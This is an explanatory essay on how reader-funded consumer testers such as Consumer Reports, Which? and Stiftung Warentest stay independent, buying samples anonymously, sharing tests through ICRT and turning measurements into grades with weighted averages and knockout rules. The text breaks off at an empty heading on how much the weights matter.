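# Reader-Funded Consumer Testing Organisations: How They Stay Independent and Solvent, and What AI Evaluators Could Copy

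## Who the consumer testers are and how they began

A consumer tester is an organisation that tests goods and services for the people who buy them and gets most of its money from its readers. Three large ones are Consumer Reports in the United States, Which? in the United Kingdom and Stiftung Warentest (roughly, "product test foundation") in Germany. They buy competing models of the same product, run the same tests on each and publish the results in a table so shoppers can compare them.

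Consumer testers help buyers judge qualities they cannot check in a shop. A person choosing a beard trimmer can see its price and feel its weight, but cannot tell whether it will still cut well in seven years. By the time they find out, they have already paid for it and the model is probably no longer sold. Stiftung Warentest's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), an annual report, describes how a laboratory finds out sooner. The trimmer cuts horsehair in a test rig until it has done seven years' work, and specialists then compare its cutting, noise and heat with its state when new. No household would build such a rig for one purchase, but the foundation puts the paid circulation of its main magazine at 285,000 copies, so the rig costs each reader very little.

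Buyers can find plenty of free judgements of products, but the seller usually pays for them. Adverts and packaging give the seller's own account, and a newspaper that depends on advertising has a reason to be lenient with its advertisers. EBSCO's reference article *Consumers Union of the United States Emerges* links the problem to industrialisation, because buyers and sellers were no longer neighbours or acquaintances and buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller.

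### The founding

Organised help in choosing between brands began in 1927, according to *Buyer Beware* (Williams, 1995), a history by the archivist of the first testing organisation's papers. That year Frederick Schlink, an engineer who had worked on standards for the US government and for industry, published *Your Money's Worth* with Stuart Chase. The book attacked the excesses of advertising and the hazards of shoddy goods, and called for independent testing. So many readers responded that Schlink, who had formed a Consumers' Club in New York, issued a first "Commodity List" on 27 October 1927.

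The list had two columns, A for products the compilers endorsed and B for those they did not. Ivory soap and Shredded Wheat went into A, and Lifebuoy and Cream of Wheat went into B. Nobody had tested any of these products for the issue. Testing began after a $10,000 grant and more than 5,000 subscribers allowed the club to incorporate as Consumers' Research in 1929. Outside laboratories and consultants did the early work. In 1933 the organisation moved to rural New Jersey, where it had room for its own laboratory, and its staff began to build testing machines. One was a sock tester with 24 wooden arms, each ending in a porcelain door knob that rubbed a sock against wire mesh. By 1935 the organisation had over 50,000 subscribers and employed 70 to 100 people.

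A strike then broke Consumers' Research apart. It ran from September to December 1935, after a summer of failed negotiations and the dismissal of three employees and a board member, according to Rutgers University Libraries' *Labor-Consumers' Research Strike Records, 1933-1953*. An encyclopedia entry, *Consumers Union*, reports that Schlink had turned down a request for a pay rise, responded to the strike with strikebreakers and private detectives, and refused mediation and arbitration. Management maintained that communists had arranged the strike to take over the organisation.

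Arthur Kallet, Schlink's co-author on the bestseller *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, sided with the strikers. In February 1936 a group under Colston Warne, an economist at Amherst College, met in New York and formed Consumers Union, as Duke University Libraries' *Early History* recounts. It published its first magazine that May. It sought the support of trade unions and reported on labour conditions as well as products. In 2012 it changed its name to Consumer Reports, which most people already called it.

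Consumers' Research carried on as a much smaller rival. Schlink sold it in the early 1980s, and it stopped testing in 1983. Williams blames Schlink and his closest associates, who gave up the chance to attract the best engineers so that they could keep control. If he is right, the damage came from inside the organisation, not from manufacturers, so who governs a tester matters as well as who pays it.

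The British organisation, Which?, directly copied the American Consumer Reports. According to Which?'s obituary *Remembering Dorothy Goodman*, Goodman, a co-founder, was an American newlywed furnishing a home in London in the mid-1950s. She knew Consumer Reports and could find nothing like it in Britain. From the summer of 1955, she and her husband Ray met with friends to compare products, at one point measuring out washing powder in the back garden. They produced a prototype magazine that covered products from prams to scouring powders.

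When Ray left for a job in the United States, one of the friends, Michael Young, took over the project. Young had already proposed a consumer body for the Labour Party's 1950 manifesto, but the politician Harold Wilson had dismissed it as "a hopeless idea". Young's group redecorated a disused garage in east London and published the first proper issue of *Which?* on 7 October 1957, with Eirlys Roberts as editor. Within a month 10,000 people had joined, and within a decade membership had reached half a million, according to Which?'s *User guide*.

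The German federal parliament, rather than volunteers or strikers, decided to create Stiftung Warentest in December 1964, according to Consumers International's *Stiftung Warentest (SW)*. Its magazine, *test*, followed in 1966.

### Three legal forms

Consumer Reports is a nonprofit organisation with no shareholders, so any surplus pays for more work. It has combined testing with campaigning since its first years.

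Which? is the brand of a charity, the Consumers' Association. According to Archives Hub's *Zuckerman Archive*, the company started in 1957 as the Association for Consumer Research and changed its name the following year. It became a registered charity in February 1987, thirty years after the first issue, according to the Charity Commission's *Consumers' Association* entry. Its legal purposes are educational, chiefly impartial research into goods and services, and ten trustees are responsible for them. The charity owns a trading company that sells the subscriptions, much as a publisher would. Trading brought in £81.5 million of the charity's £83.7 million income in the year to June 2025, and the profits go back into the charity's work.

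Stiftung Warentest has neither shareholders nor members. The BDI, the federation of German industry, describes it to companies as a foundation under private law that the Federal Republic set up. Stiftung Warentest's *Satzung* (2014), its statutes in the version of November 2014, gives it the fixed purpose of protecting consumers through comparative testing and published results. The statutes exclude the political representation of consumers' interests, whereas Which? and Consumer Reports lobby governments.

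As founder, the federal government names the seven members of the supervisory board, who must have no conflicting business interests, and the board appoints the executive. The government also names the 18 members of an advisory council. Six are independent experts, and for the other twelve it is supposed to follow nominations from outside bodies, with six seats for the consumer side and six for industry and commerce. The government can send a non-voting observer to meetings, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive. Only the supervisory board can do that, and only for serious cause, such as a breach of the duty of objectivity and neutrality.

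Industry holds six of the council's 18 seats, too few to block a test alone. According to the foundation's website, the council can veto planned projects, but the voting rules limit this power. A simple majority can send a proposed test back to a further meeting. To block it there, three quarters of all members, or 14 people, must object in writing with reasons, so the industry members would need eight allies among the consumer representatives and independent experts. Even then, the executive may go ahead if all seven supervisory board members agree.

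A more plausible risk is that news of a test leaks. The executive must inform the council of planned comparative tests at least 18 days before the council meets, so the members nominated by industry learn early which products will be tested. Under the statutes they must keep this confidential until publication, but they may consult specialists from their own industry where the work requires it. With the supervisory board's consent, the executive can withhold a project from the council while it has reason to fear that the results would not be objective.

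### One test, from choice to publication

Stiftung Warentest's annual report describes, in order, the steps in its product tests. The organisation ran 133 of these tests in 2023.

Staff first review readers' suggestions and their own ideas, look at market research and consult other test organisations. They then draw up a publication plan and take it to the advisory council. After that, they survey what is on sale, set the criteria for inclusion, choose the models and buy the samples in shops.

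Next they draft a test programme, which lists the properties to measure and the methods for measuring them. A panel of three to ten specialists advises on it, with at least one member each from the consumer side, industry and neutral experts. The foundation then settles the programme and sends it to the manufacturers. According to the published procedure, the foundation has already bought the products by this point. If that holds in practice, manufacturers cannot use the programme to tune the units under test.

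The foundation commissions an independent laboratory to carry out the measurements. For a test of cordless lawnmowers published in April 2023, the laboratory measured, among other things, how much lawn each mower could cut on one battery charge. Some cut more than three times the area of others. The laboratory also ran an endurance test meant to simulate ten years of use, during which one mower caught fire and destroyed the rig and other mowers waiting to be tested. Nobody was hurt, and nobody could establish the cause.

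When the laboratory's report arrives, the foundation's staff evaluate it and send each supplier the objective data for its product, so the supplier can point out any faulty measurement. Staff turn the measurements into ratings and weight them into an overall grade, on a scale from "very good" to "unsatisfactory". If a test covers only some aspects of quality, the foundation publishes the separate ratings without an overall grade.

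Editors then write the article and the table, and the text is checked before publication. The BDI advises its readers that suppliers can ask for a PDF of the article one day before the magazine goes on sale, so that their press and sales staff can prepare. The lawnmower article came out on schedule, with seven tips for looking after batteries instead of endurance ratings.

Tests of services work in a similar way, except that trained testers pose as customers and take notes. They have done this at opticians and insurance brokers, for example.

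### Four rules, and the refusal of advertising

Consumer testers base their claim to independence on four rules. They buy their samples anonymously instead of testing ones that manufacturers have chosen. They carry no advertising. They control whether and how manufacturers may use their ratings in marketing, in some cases by selling a licence. And they publish their methods, so that readers and manufacturers can see how they reached a verdict. The Commodity List of 1927 shows why the last rule matters. Subscribers could read that one soap was good and another bad, but had no way to discover that neither judgement was based on a test.

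The refusal of advertising is the easiest rule for readers to check, because they can leaf through the magazine. An ordinary magazine may keep its advertising sales staff away from its reviewers, but readers have to take that on trust. Turning away only the companies it is about to test would not work for a tester that covers mattresses, mobile phones, sausages and pension funds, because nearly every large advertiser would sooner or later be in a test.

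The early testers also met opposition from the press. Williams notes that *Time* magazine refused to carry adverts for Consumers' Research in the 1930s. *Time*'s *Guinea Pigs Friends*, published after the split, reports on a press campaign whose two main targets, both unnamed, were Schlink and Kallet. Supporting editorials were due to run every month in 20 Hearst daily newspapers with a combined circulation of 4.5 million.

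All three organisations refuse advertising, but their rules differ. The German rule is the most exact, because it is in the statutes. Stiftung Warentest may not publish adverts by commercial companies or their associations, whether paid or free. The ban on free adverts matters because a free advert can be a favour that someone later returns. The same section permits gifts from third parties if they do not endanger independence and the supervisory board consents. It also lets the foundation sell results it has already published. A manufacturer's own advert that displays the foundation's logo falls outside the ban, because the manufacturer publishes it. The foundation lists such use among the ways its results reach the public.

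Which? says in *Our heritage* that readers will not see adverts in its magazine or on its websites, and elsewhere it describes itself as free of advertisers, shareholders and "political paymasters". This leaves room for other commercial activity, such as the mortgage advice business Which? launched in 2010. *Our heritage* says that all the money made "through commercial means" goes back into the organisation's work.

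Consumer Reports has the broadest slogan. On a page for job applicants, it promises "No advertising, sponsorships, or free samples for testing". In 2016 it called itself "Unconstrained by advertising or other commercial influences". Yet on the page for applicants it also mentions growing its "affiliate marketing programs", in which a retailer pays a commission when a reader follows a link from a publisher's site and buys something.

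Whether affiliate links count as advertising depends on what the ban is for. They are acceptable if the ban is meant to stop a manufacturer from buying space next to its own rating, because the retailer pays and typically sells competing brands as well. But they are not acceptable if it is meant to keep the tester's income independent of what readers buy, since a tester on commission earns nothing when a reader takes its advice to keep an old machine for another year.

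## Buying products anonymously and sharing tests across borders

A tester that takes no advertising can still publish a misleading result if the manufacturer picks the unit that goes to the laboratory. Consumer Reports, Which? and Stiftung Warentest therefore buy most of their samples anonymously at the normal retail price. This is slow and expensive, and it leaves them with only a few units of each model. The expense also gives testers in different countries a reason to share the cost of tests.

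### How the shoppers work

Consumer Reports buys products at full retail price through its staff and anonymous "secret shoppers" around the United States, according to *Research & Testing*, a description of its methods. The shoppers buy house paint and food in several parts of the country because these can vary with climate or region.

Consumer Reports had 94 secret shoppers in 2008, according to Consumerist's *The Secret Lives Of Consumer Reports Secret Shoppers* (2008), a short post about a *Wired* report. One of them, Jon, needed nine pints of ice cream from the same production line and date, presumably so that every taster would judge the same ice cream. He stacked pints on the supermarket floor while he looked for them, and when an employee objected, he chanted about counting the vanilla until the employee went away. Other shoppers had to invent reasons for buying five different washing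 machines at once.

Secret shoppers need to keep good records as well as have good excuses ready. Consumerist, then owned by Consumer Reports, advertised for new shoppers in California, Oregon, New York and Maryland in *Consumer Reports Hiring Secret Shoppers In 4 States* (2013). The freelance job paid $12 an hour plus petrol, and Consumer Reports wanted organised people who were comfortable with spreadsheets.

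Consumer Reports staff buy the cars themselves. Jennifer Stockburger, who ran the organisation's test track in Connecticut, described the routine to Glinton (2019) in *'Consumer Reports' Director Offers An Inside Take On The Car Testing Process*. Many staff visit five or six dealerships a year. If they suspect that a dealer has recognised them, they leave and buy elsewhere. The dealer sees the name Consumer Reports only on the final cheque and paperwork, when it is too late to prepare a special car. Consumer Reports tests about 50 cars a year and spent more than $2 million on them in one recent year, or roughly $40,000 per car. It recovers some of the money by auctioning tested goods to its own staff, Rees Sheridan reports in *Tried and trusted*.

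Stiftung Warentest also buys in shops, so it cannot start a test until a product is on the shelf. This is a problem with goods that discount supermarkets sell only briefly. For these, the foundation runs quick tests, usually of a single model, and publishes the results online within a few days. It ran 31 quick tests of special offers and new products in 2017, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2017* (2017).

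### Testing services in secret

Some car dealers told Consumer Reports' buyers, after seeing the cheque, that they would have treated them much better if they had known who the car was for. This suggests that the disguise works, although Stockburger is the only source for the story. It also shows why secrecy matters even more when testing a service, because a bank adviser who recognises a tester can give better advice on the spot, whereas a dealer who recognises a buyer at the till cannot change the car.

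Stiftung Warentest ran 53 tests of services in 2017, 33 of them on investments and pensions. The foundation sends testers who pose as customers, inspects premises, checks contract terms, and questions providers and experts. It can check contract terms openly because they are the same whoever reads them, but the quality of advice is harder to judge from documents. In a practical test of mortgage advice that year, only 4 of 21 banks and brokers earned a "good", and 7 received one of the two lowest grades.

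The foundation sends manufacturers the test programme once it has bought the units, but it sends service providers the final version only during the evaluation, after the covert visits are over. A bank that saw the programme earlier could brief its branches.

When a market has a great many providers, covert visits can cover only a small share of them. The foundation sometimes combines a few such visits with a scientific assessment of the subject, which it considers especially suitable for medical topics. It then does not name the providers. Visits to a handful of practices can show that a problem exists, but they would be little help to a patient choosing among thousands of others, and naming the few visited would single them out by chance.

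### What a supplied sample can hide

Manufacturers routinely lend new cars to journalists, and some of these cars differ from the ones in the showroom. The 2012 Volkswagen Passat is a well-documented example. Jon Linkov's *Are Volkswagen's media vehicles the same as what you can buy?* (Consumer Reports, 2011) describes an early press car with plastic covers over both boot-lid hinges. Photographs of press cars taken by *Car and Driver* and Edmunds also appeared to show the covers. Consumer Reports then bought three Passats in different versions from dealers, and all three had a cover only on the hinge that carried the wiring.

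Linkov admitted that a missing piece of plastic was a small matter, but asked what else a manufacturer might do if it would go to that trouble to avoid criticism. He wrote that the organisation had encountered altered suspensions, reprogrammed computers, specially rebuilt engines and extra sound insulation, but he gave no model or date for any of them. His other evidence was his colleagues' impression that some press cars felt slightly quicker, quieter or sharper to steer than the ones they later bought.

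The hinge covers are therefore much better evidence than the rest, but even they do not prove intent, because Volkswagen may have built the early cars to a specification that it later made cheaper. Either way, a review of the press car would have misled buyers who relied on it, so the case for buying at retail does not depend on proving that a manufacturer meant to deceive.

A lender can also make its product look better without altering it, by sending the most expensive version. Consumer Reports staff said in a podcast that carmakers rarely lend anything else. *Consumer Reports Explains How It Manages New Vehicle Testing Bias*, a Torque News article by a motoring journalist, disputes this. He had recently driven a basic Ford Maverick that cost $23,000, and had borrowed cheaper versions from Volkswagen, General Motors, Honda and Toyota. He thinks carmakers lend expensive versions mainly because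 reviewers cannot assess equipment that is missing from the car. Even with that innocent motive, the reader gets a review of a car that many buyers will not choose.

Buying at retail deals with these problems because the manufacturer does not know which unit the tester will buy. It does not protect against a product that can recognise test conditions by itself, because a unit bought in a shop will behave just as misleadingly as one supplied by the manufacturer.

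### Renting, ordering direct and other exceptions

Consumer Reports rents press cars from manufacturers for early impressions and insists that they accept payment. It does this because it cannot buy every new model, waiting lists can last for months, and readers want to know about a car when it appears. Mike Quincy, a member of the car team, said in the podcast that Consumer Reports keeps the rented cars out of its reliability work and measured tests.

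Consumer Reports' *2022 Kia EV6 Debuts With Plenty of Power and Engaging Handling* (2022) shows the two stages. For the first article, in March 2022, the organisation rented the most expensive version of this electric car, which started at $55,900. It then bought a cheaper version, starting at $50,900, drove it 2,000 miles to run it in, and put it through more than 50 tests.

Paying rent removes any sense of owing the manufacturer a favour, but Kia still chose the car. It therefore matters that the rented car stays out of the ratings. Readers of a first article may still form an opinion that the later test does not change, especially if they buy before the test comes out.

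Buying a product early can leave testers with an expensive version that later buyers can avoid. Consumer Reports got one of the first Tesla Model 3 cars because it had bought Teslas before and put down a deposit quickly. Tesla was building only one well-equipped configuration at first, with a $9,000 long-range battery and $5,000 of comfort features. Consumer Reports added $8,000 of driver-assistance software so that it could evaluate it, which brought the price to $59,000. It therefore ended up with much the same kind of car it might have received as a press loan, although anyone else at the front of the queue would have received the same configuration.

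Timing is also a problem for food testers. According to Which?'s *How we test food and drink*, staff check that a product will stay on the market, then buy most samples in shops. They order products for Christmas taste tests directly, probably because the tests must happen before the products reach the shelves.

When the German motoring club ADAC, which also tests products, cannot buy a product anonymously, its rule is to take a sample at random from a larger stock. The supplier may know that a test is coming but cannot choose the unit. This works as long as the supplier has not improved the whole stock, which would be more expensive the larger the stock is.

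### How much a few units can show

Even a fair sample may be too small. Consumer Reports has only one example of most car models. It tests about 500 tyres a year to rate about 50 models, or about ten tyres per model, and these have to cover up to a dozen different tests.

Testing one unit is enough if the property is the same in every unit. In 2017 two child car seats came loose from their mountings in Stiftung Warentest's frontal crash test, and the foundation warned the public before it published the other results. If the mounting was badly designed, every seat of that model had the same weakness, and testing ten more would have added little. That year the foundation also issued an early warning about a camomile tea with an extreme level of contaminants. Contamination can vary between batches, so testing one packet is less informative about others. The warning was still reasonable, since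 people could have bought the same batch.

Faults that arise in the factory affect only some units. If a share *p* of all units is faulty and a tester buys *n* units at random, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one faulty unit is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of dishwashers leave the factory with a bad pump, a tester who buys one has a 5% chance of finding the fault. With three, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

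| Units bought | 1% of units faulty | 5% of units faulty | 20% of units faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 49% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 59 | 45% | 95% | over 99% |

To have a 95% chance of finding the bad pump, the tester would need 59 dishwashers of the same model, or 1,180 for a comparison of 20 models. No tester could regularly afford that, so a good grade in a laboratory test is weak evidence that few units are defective.

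Small samples also make some good products look bad. If 5% of each model's units are faulty and the tester buys one unit of each of 20 models, there is a 64% chance that at least one of those units is faulty. That model may then finish last although it is no worse than its rivals. This is a reason to show manufacturers the measurements before publication, as Stiftung Warentest does, and to buy another unit when a result looks odd.

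The calculation assumes that the units are independent, but shoppers sometimes deliberately buy units from the same batch. Nine pints of ice cream from nine different batches would give a 37% chance of catching a problem that affected 5% of batches. Nine pints from one line on one date give only a 5% chance, because they all come from the same batch. Jon's method was right for comparing flavours, where differences between batches would confuse the tasters, but it would have been wrong for finding an occasional bad batch. Buying paint in several regions is better for finding bad batches but worse for comparing products.

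Consumer Reports looks for uncommon faults by surveying owners instead of buying more units. In a typical year it invites about 3 million members to report on products they own, in up to 40 categories. Stockburger told Glinton that owners of the Tesla Model 3 had reported problems with glass, and that the rear window of the organisation's own car had cracked too. The crack made the reports more vivid, but only the survey could show how common the problem was.

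### Joint tests through ICRT

Many products are sold in the same form in several countries, so it would be wasteful for a German, a British and a Hong Kong tester each to hire a laboratory to measure the same camera. International Consumer Research and Testing (ICRT), a non-profit company based in Britain and owned by its member consumer organisations, lets them share a single test. ICRT dates from 1990 and says it has more than 30 members covering 34 countries. The largest organisations have more than five million subscribers or members and the smallest fewer than 10,000.

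ICRT's entry conditions resemble the rules that the big testers set for themselves. Its *Application for membership of International Consumer Research & Testing* (September 2021) requires members to work exclusively in the interest of consumers, publish no paid advertising and take no money from anyone who promotes a party-political cause. Subsidies and sponsorship must not influence their independence. Applicants may receive subsidies, since the form lists "government funded agency" as a type of organisation, but they have to declare what they receive.

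Members must also require readers to register, subscribe or pay per article to see ICRT's comparative tests online. This is probably because a free article in one country would undercut members selling the same results elsewhere, since readers can translate a web page in seconds. The rule protects the income that pays for the tests, but also keeps the results from people who will not register or pay.

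ICRT has three classes of share. In 2021 an A share cost €60,000 plus an annual fee of €143,424, and its holder appointed a director to ICRT's board. A B share cost €10,371, with an annual fee of €33,032 in Europe and €14,682 elsewhere. A C share cost €16, with an annual fee of €6,000. The largest members paid about 24 times as much a year as the smallest, and in exchange had the most direct say in how ICRT was run.

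A joint test begins when members find they are planning to test the same kind of product. Stiftung Warentest, for instance, coordinates its plans with other test organisations before settling its own publication plan. One member can then lead the test. In 2017 Stiftung Warentest led the joint tests of cameras, internet security software and child car seats, and took part in those of smartphones, televisions, and fridges and freezers.

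The members need a single test programme, because measurements from different methods cannot go into the same table. Devex's directory entry *International Consumer Research & Testing Institute (ICRT)* lists developing common test programmes and evaluation methods among ICRT's tasks, along with a legal framework that sets the rules for joint tests. ICRT uses about 50 independent laboratories around the world to do the measuring.

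ICRT runs more than 60 large tests continuously, along with many smaller one-off tests. Stiftung Warentest's annual report mentions joint programmes that cover more than a hundred products a year. The laboratory tests new models as they come out, and the foundation adds the results to an online database without waiting for the next magazine. This suits televisions and phones, which manufacturers replace often and sell in many countries. It would help much less with bread or sausages, because the brands are mostly local.

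The same laboratory measurements can legitimately lead to different grades from different members. Each member needs a contact person with a scientific or technical degree to handle the test data, and Stiftung Warentest, for one, does its own weighting. Suppose a fridge scores 90 out of 100 for cooling and 50 for energy use. A tester that gives cooling 70% of the weight arrives at 78 points. Another that gives energy use 60%, perhaps because electricity is expensive in its country, arrives at 66. ICRT's work on common evaluation methods should narrow such differences, but members have good reason to keep some of them to serve their own readers.

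### What sharing saves

How much a member organisation saves by sharing tests depends on how many models are sold in several countries. Suppose ten members each want to compare 30 washing machines, and testing one machine costs €5,000. Each would pay €150,000 alone. If 20 of the models are sold in all ten countries, the members can split the €100,000 cost of testing those. Each then pays €10,000 for the shared tests and €50,000 for the ten models sold only in its own country, a total of €60,000 and a saving of 60%. With only five models in common, each would pay €127,500 and save 15%.

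Small testers gain most from sharing. For a magazine with 10,000 subscribers, sharing cuts the cost of this one comparison from €15 to €6 per subscriber. An organisation with five million subscribers would spend only 3 cents per subscriber without sharing, but it can use the savings to run more tests.

The savings have to cover the annual fee. If members pay for tests on top of that fee, a European B member would recover its €33,032 with one test like the first, or with two if only five models were in common. Keith Kwok of the Hong Kong Consumer Council, a member since 1990, says that membership brings "substantial cost savings", which the Council uses for more tests of its own, and that it learns from other members' expertise. His statement contains no figures, and ICRT publishes it on its website to attract members. The Council's decades of membership are somewhat better evidence that the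 fee is worth paying.

### One laboratory error in many countries

If a laboratory sets up a machine wrongly in a joint test, every member that uses the data can publish the mistake. Members weight the results themselves, but changing the weights does not correct a wrong measurement. ICRT has more large continuous programmes than laboratories, so some laboratories must serve several programmes. A fault in one laboratory's equipment or routine could therefore affect results for more than one kind of product.

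Joint tests do not necessarily lead to more wrong results being published. Suppose that any test programme has a 2% chance of a serious mistake. If ten organisations test separately, on average 0.2 of them will publish a wrong result. If they share one programme, there is a 2% chance that all ten will, so the average is still 0.2. Sharing makes errors rarer but more widespread, which is worse for a manufacturer because a bad grade in ten countries at once is harder to survive than a bad grade in one.

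The more serious problem with a joint test is that mistakes are harder to notice. When ten testers work separately and one condemns a camera that the other nine praise, somebody is likely to ask why. A joint test leaves no separate results to compare. A shopper who finds the same verdict in a German and a Danish magazine may think one confirms the other, when both have printed the same measurement.

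Another risk of joint samples is that a model sold under the same name may differ between countries, which would make a unit bought in one a poor guide for buyers in the other. Products can vary even within a country, which is why Consumer Reports buys paint in several parts of one. Members therefore have to check that the models are identical, which takes more effort than comparing names.

Testers can spend part of the savings on checking the shared results. In the washing machine example, each tester saves €90,000. If each of the ten put €10,000 of that into a common fund, the resulting €100,000 would pay for testing a second unit of all 20 shared models, preferably in another laboratory. A repeat in another laboratory would catch both a faulty unit and a faulty set-up, and each tester would still pay less than half of what it would have paid alone.

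## Turning measurements into an overall grade

A laboratory that tests hand creams sends the testing organisation skin moisture readings, volunteers' scores and notes about the labels, but a shopper wants to know which cream to buy. The organisation therefore has to decide how good each result is, how much each property counts, and whether one bad result should outweigh several good ones.

### Who decides what to measure

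Industry holds six seats on Stiftung Warentest's Advisory Council, which give it a say in whether a test takes place but not enough votes to block one alone. Its representatives on the specialist panel for each test can also argue for a milder criterion while the programme is still a draft, but the foundation makes the decision.

German industry prepares carefully for this work. The BDI has a clearing office for dealings with the foundation, and it issued a new edition of its guide for industry's experts with added advice on tests of companies' social responsibility (BDI, 2016). In a shorter leaflet, it recommends that a company put one person in charge of following a test and involve the relevant departments early. Such preparation can improve a test, because a manufacturer's engineers know which measurements are hard to repeat. It also helps industry argue for criteria that suit its products.

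In Stiftung Warentest's published procedure, staff grade and weight the results after the laboratory has reported. This does no harm if they apply weights that the panel has already discussed. But if they can still change the weights, they can see which product each change would favour. Fixing the weights before the measurements begin would remove doubt about whether the results influenced them.

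Consumer Reports' own staff design its test programme, using members' suggestions, market data and studies of how people use a product. They treat industry standards as a minimum and design further tests to find the best models. According to its guide *Rating Methods*, from about 2022, Consumer Reports also holds webinars to tell industry about changes in scoring. It notes with approval that some companies build its tests into their own quality checks.

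### The weighted average

Stiftung Warentest grades on a scale like the one in German schools, where low numbers are good. Grades from 0.5 to 1.5 are "very good", 1.6 to 2.5 "good", 2.6 to 3.5 "satisfactory", 3.6 to 4.5 "sufficient" and 4.6 to 5.5 "unsatisfactory". Each property gets a grade *g* and a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 100%. The overall grade *G* starts as the weighted average:

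*G* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

Suppose an appliance gets 1.8 for function (weighted 50%), 1.5 for handling (30%) and 4.8 for durability (20%). Its weighted average is 0.90 + 0.45 + 0.96 = 2.31, which is "good", even though the appliance is likely to break.

This happens because an average lets properties offset each other at a fixed rate. Here, a one-grade gain in function makes up for a loss of two and a half grades in durability. That rate is reasonable when all the products are sturdy and differ only slightly in durability, but it makes little sense when one of them falls apart.

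A small weight also limits how much a bad result can worsen the overall grade. The scale is five grades wide, so a property with a 5% weight can shift the average by at most 0.25. Raising the weight would make bad results count for more, but it would also magnify trivial differences between sound products. Durability should count for a lot when it is poor and for little otherwise, which a fixed weight cannot do.

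### Knockout rules

A knockout rule solves the problem by letting one bad result cap or lower the overall grade. If the appliance's overall grade can be at most half a grade better than its durability grade of 4.8, it becomes 4.3, and the verdict drops from "good" to "sufficient".

Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg's *Taugt das was oder kann das weg?* (2019), a teaching unit from a regional consumer advice centre, reprints several of the foundation's tests with their rules, including a December 2018 test of 17 hand creams for dry skin. Twenty people used each cream for two weeks, and the laboratory measured the moisture in the skin of their forearms before the first use and about 16 hours after the last. Care of the skin counted for 40% of the overall grade, the feel of the skin 20%, application 20%, packaging 10%, and labelling and advertising claims 10%.

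The foundation set three knockouts:

- If care was only "satisfactory", the overall grade could not be better than the care grade.
- If packaging, labelling or the result for Lilial, a fragrance ingredient, was only "sufficient", the overall grade became half a grade worse.
- If the cream's absorption into the skin was only "satisfactory", the grade for application could not be better.

Lilial had a weight of 0%, so it could affect the result only through the knockout. The other grades for Florena's olive oil cream averaged 2.3 ("good"), but because the cream contained Lilial, its published grade was 2.9 ("satisfactory"). The foundation explained that the EU's scientific committee on consumer safety could not name a safe concentration of Lilial.

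Kiehl's hand salve had one of the two best care grades, 1.0. Its average of about 2.0 would have put it second, but it finished joint tenth with 2.5 because its ingredients list omitted limonene, an allergen the laboratory had found in it. Buyers with an allergy would welcome the deduction, but others might reasonably prefer the salve for its care grade. They can see that grade only if the table prints the grades separately, as the foundation's does.

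In a May 2019 test of 18 Bluetooth headphones, durability counted for just 5% of the grade. The Skullcandy Riff, at about €48, sounded better than the test winner, but its durability was only "sufficient" at 3.9. Its separate grades average about 2.3, level with the models in joint second place, but the foundation gave it 2.6. The knockout therefore worsened its grade by about 0.3, from "good" to "satisfactory". Bose's on-ear model also lost marks, because its head cushion contained high levels of certain hydrocarbons. The levels were close to, but within, the limit for a German safety mark, so a product can meet the safety limit and still trigger a knockout.

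Kassensturz, a Swiss consumer television programme, made the general case for such rules when it defended a test of hand mixers. A critic had objected that people use a mixer only briefly, and noise had a weight of only 10%. The programme answered that a property with a small weight can still spoil a product, for instance if a part jams, the user could get hurt, or the noise makes conversation in the kitchen impossible.

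The drawback is that a tiny difference can trigger a large penalty. In a vacuum cleaner test of April 2012, Stiftung Warentest marked a model down by a full grade if its environmental properties were "unsatisfactory". Rohn and Weihe (2013), in *Sind Rankings inhärent willkürlich?* ("Are rankings inherently arbitrary?"), describe a hypothetical model that averages 2.2 but gets 4.6 for environmental properties, which worsens its overall grade to 3.2. With 4.5, it would have kept its 2.2. If the laboratory cannot reliably tell a 4.5 from a 4.6, chance decides between "good" and "satisfactory". The chocolate maker Ritter Sport went to court over a grade that depended on the labelling of a single flavouring.

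Testers can soften this jump. The headphone rules deducted more for a worse triggering grade, so a model just over the line would lose little. A cap that applies at every level, like the one on the invented appliance, has no jump. Durability of 4.5 gives an overall grade of 4.0, and 4.6 gives 4.1. But then durability alone sets the grade, so a fragile appliance gets the same grade whether it works brilliantly or tolerably.

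### Percentage scores with a bar on the label

Which? gives each product a percentage instead of a school grade. *How we test laptops* describes a score calculated purely from the laboratory's measurements and ratings. Stockton's *How we test televisions*, an older guide, gives the weights as 45% for picture, 25% for sound, 10% each for ease of use and smart features, and 5% each for connections and energy efficiency. Price does not affect the score. A television needs more than 70% to be a Best Buy, and one with 45% or less is a Don't Buy.

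Under these weights, a television can pass the Best Buy mark despite a serious weakness. One with 92% for picture, 20% for sound and 80% for everything else would score 70.4% overall, although viewers might struggle to follow the dialogue.

Which? also has knockouts, but they affect only the recommendation, not the score. According to Which?, a product cannot be a Best Buy if the organisation's owner surveys show it to be unreliable, however well it does in the laboratory. Staff also assess accessibility before they award the label. A product with a serious safety fault can become a Don't Buy even if it scores above the usual 45% limit.

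Consumer Reports' Overall Score, out of 100, combines laboratory results with predicted reliability and owner satisfaction from member surveys. For household products and electronics, *Rating Methods* gives maximum weights of 20% for reliability, 5% for owner satisfaction and 40% for data privacy and security. The weights vary by product. Reliability counts for more in a large appliance than in most electronics, and privacy counts for more in a router than in a connected coffee maker.

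When it wrote that guide, Consumer Reports also barred brands with poor or fair predicted reliability from its "Recommended" label. Its *Buying Guide 2025* defines recommended products as top-scoring models without brand reliability problems, while its *Buying Guide 2026* defines them as the top-scoring models in each category. The newer definition may just be shorter, but a reader comparing the two cannot tell whether the exclusion still applies.

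Consumer Reports builds some penalties into a car's overall score. *What Goes Into CR's Overall Score for Cars* explains that a car gains points if every version comes with proven safety systems such as automatic emergency braking. It loses points if it can steer and keep its distance by itself but does not properly check that the driver is paying attention. Unlike a cap, this kind of deduction can be offset by strengths elsewhere.

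If a knockout doesn't change the score, the score still describes performance, so a reader can see that an unreliable washing machine washes well. But that machine will also appear near the top of a table sorted by score, and the only warning may be a missing logo. Stiftung Warentest lowers the overall grade instead, which is safer for readers who look at nothing else. It also prints an asterisk beside each grade that triggered a knockout, so other readers can find the reason.

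### How much the weights matter

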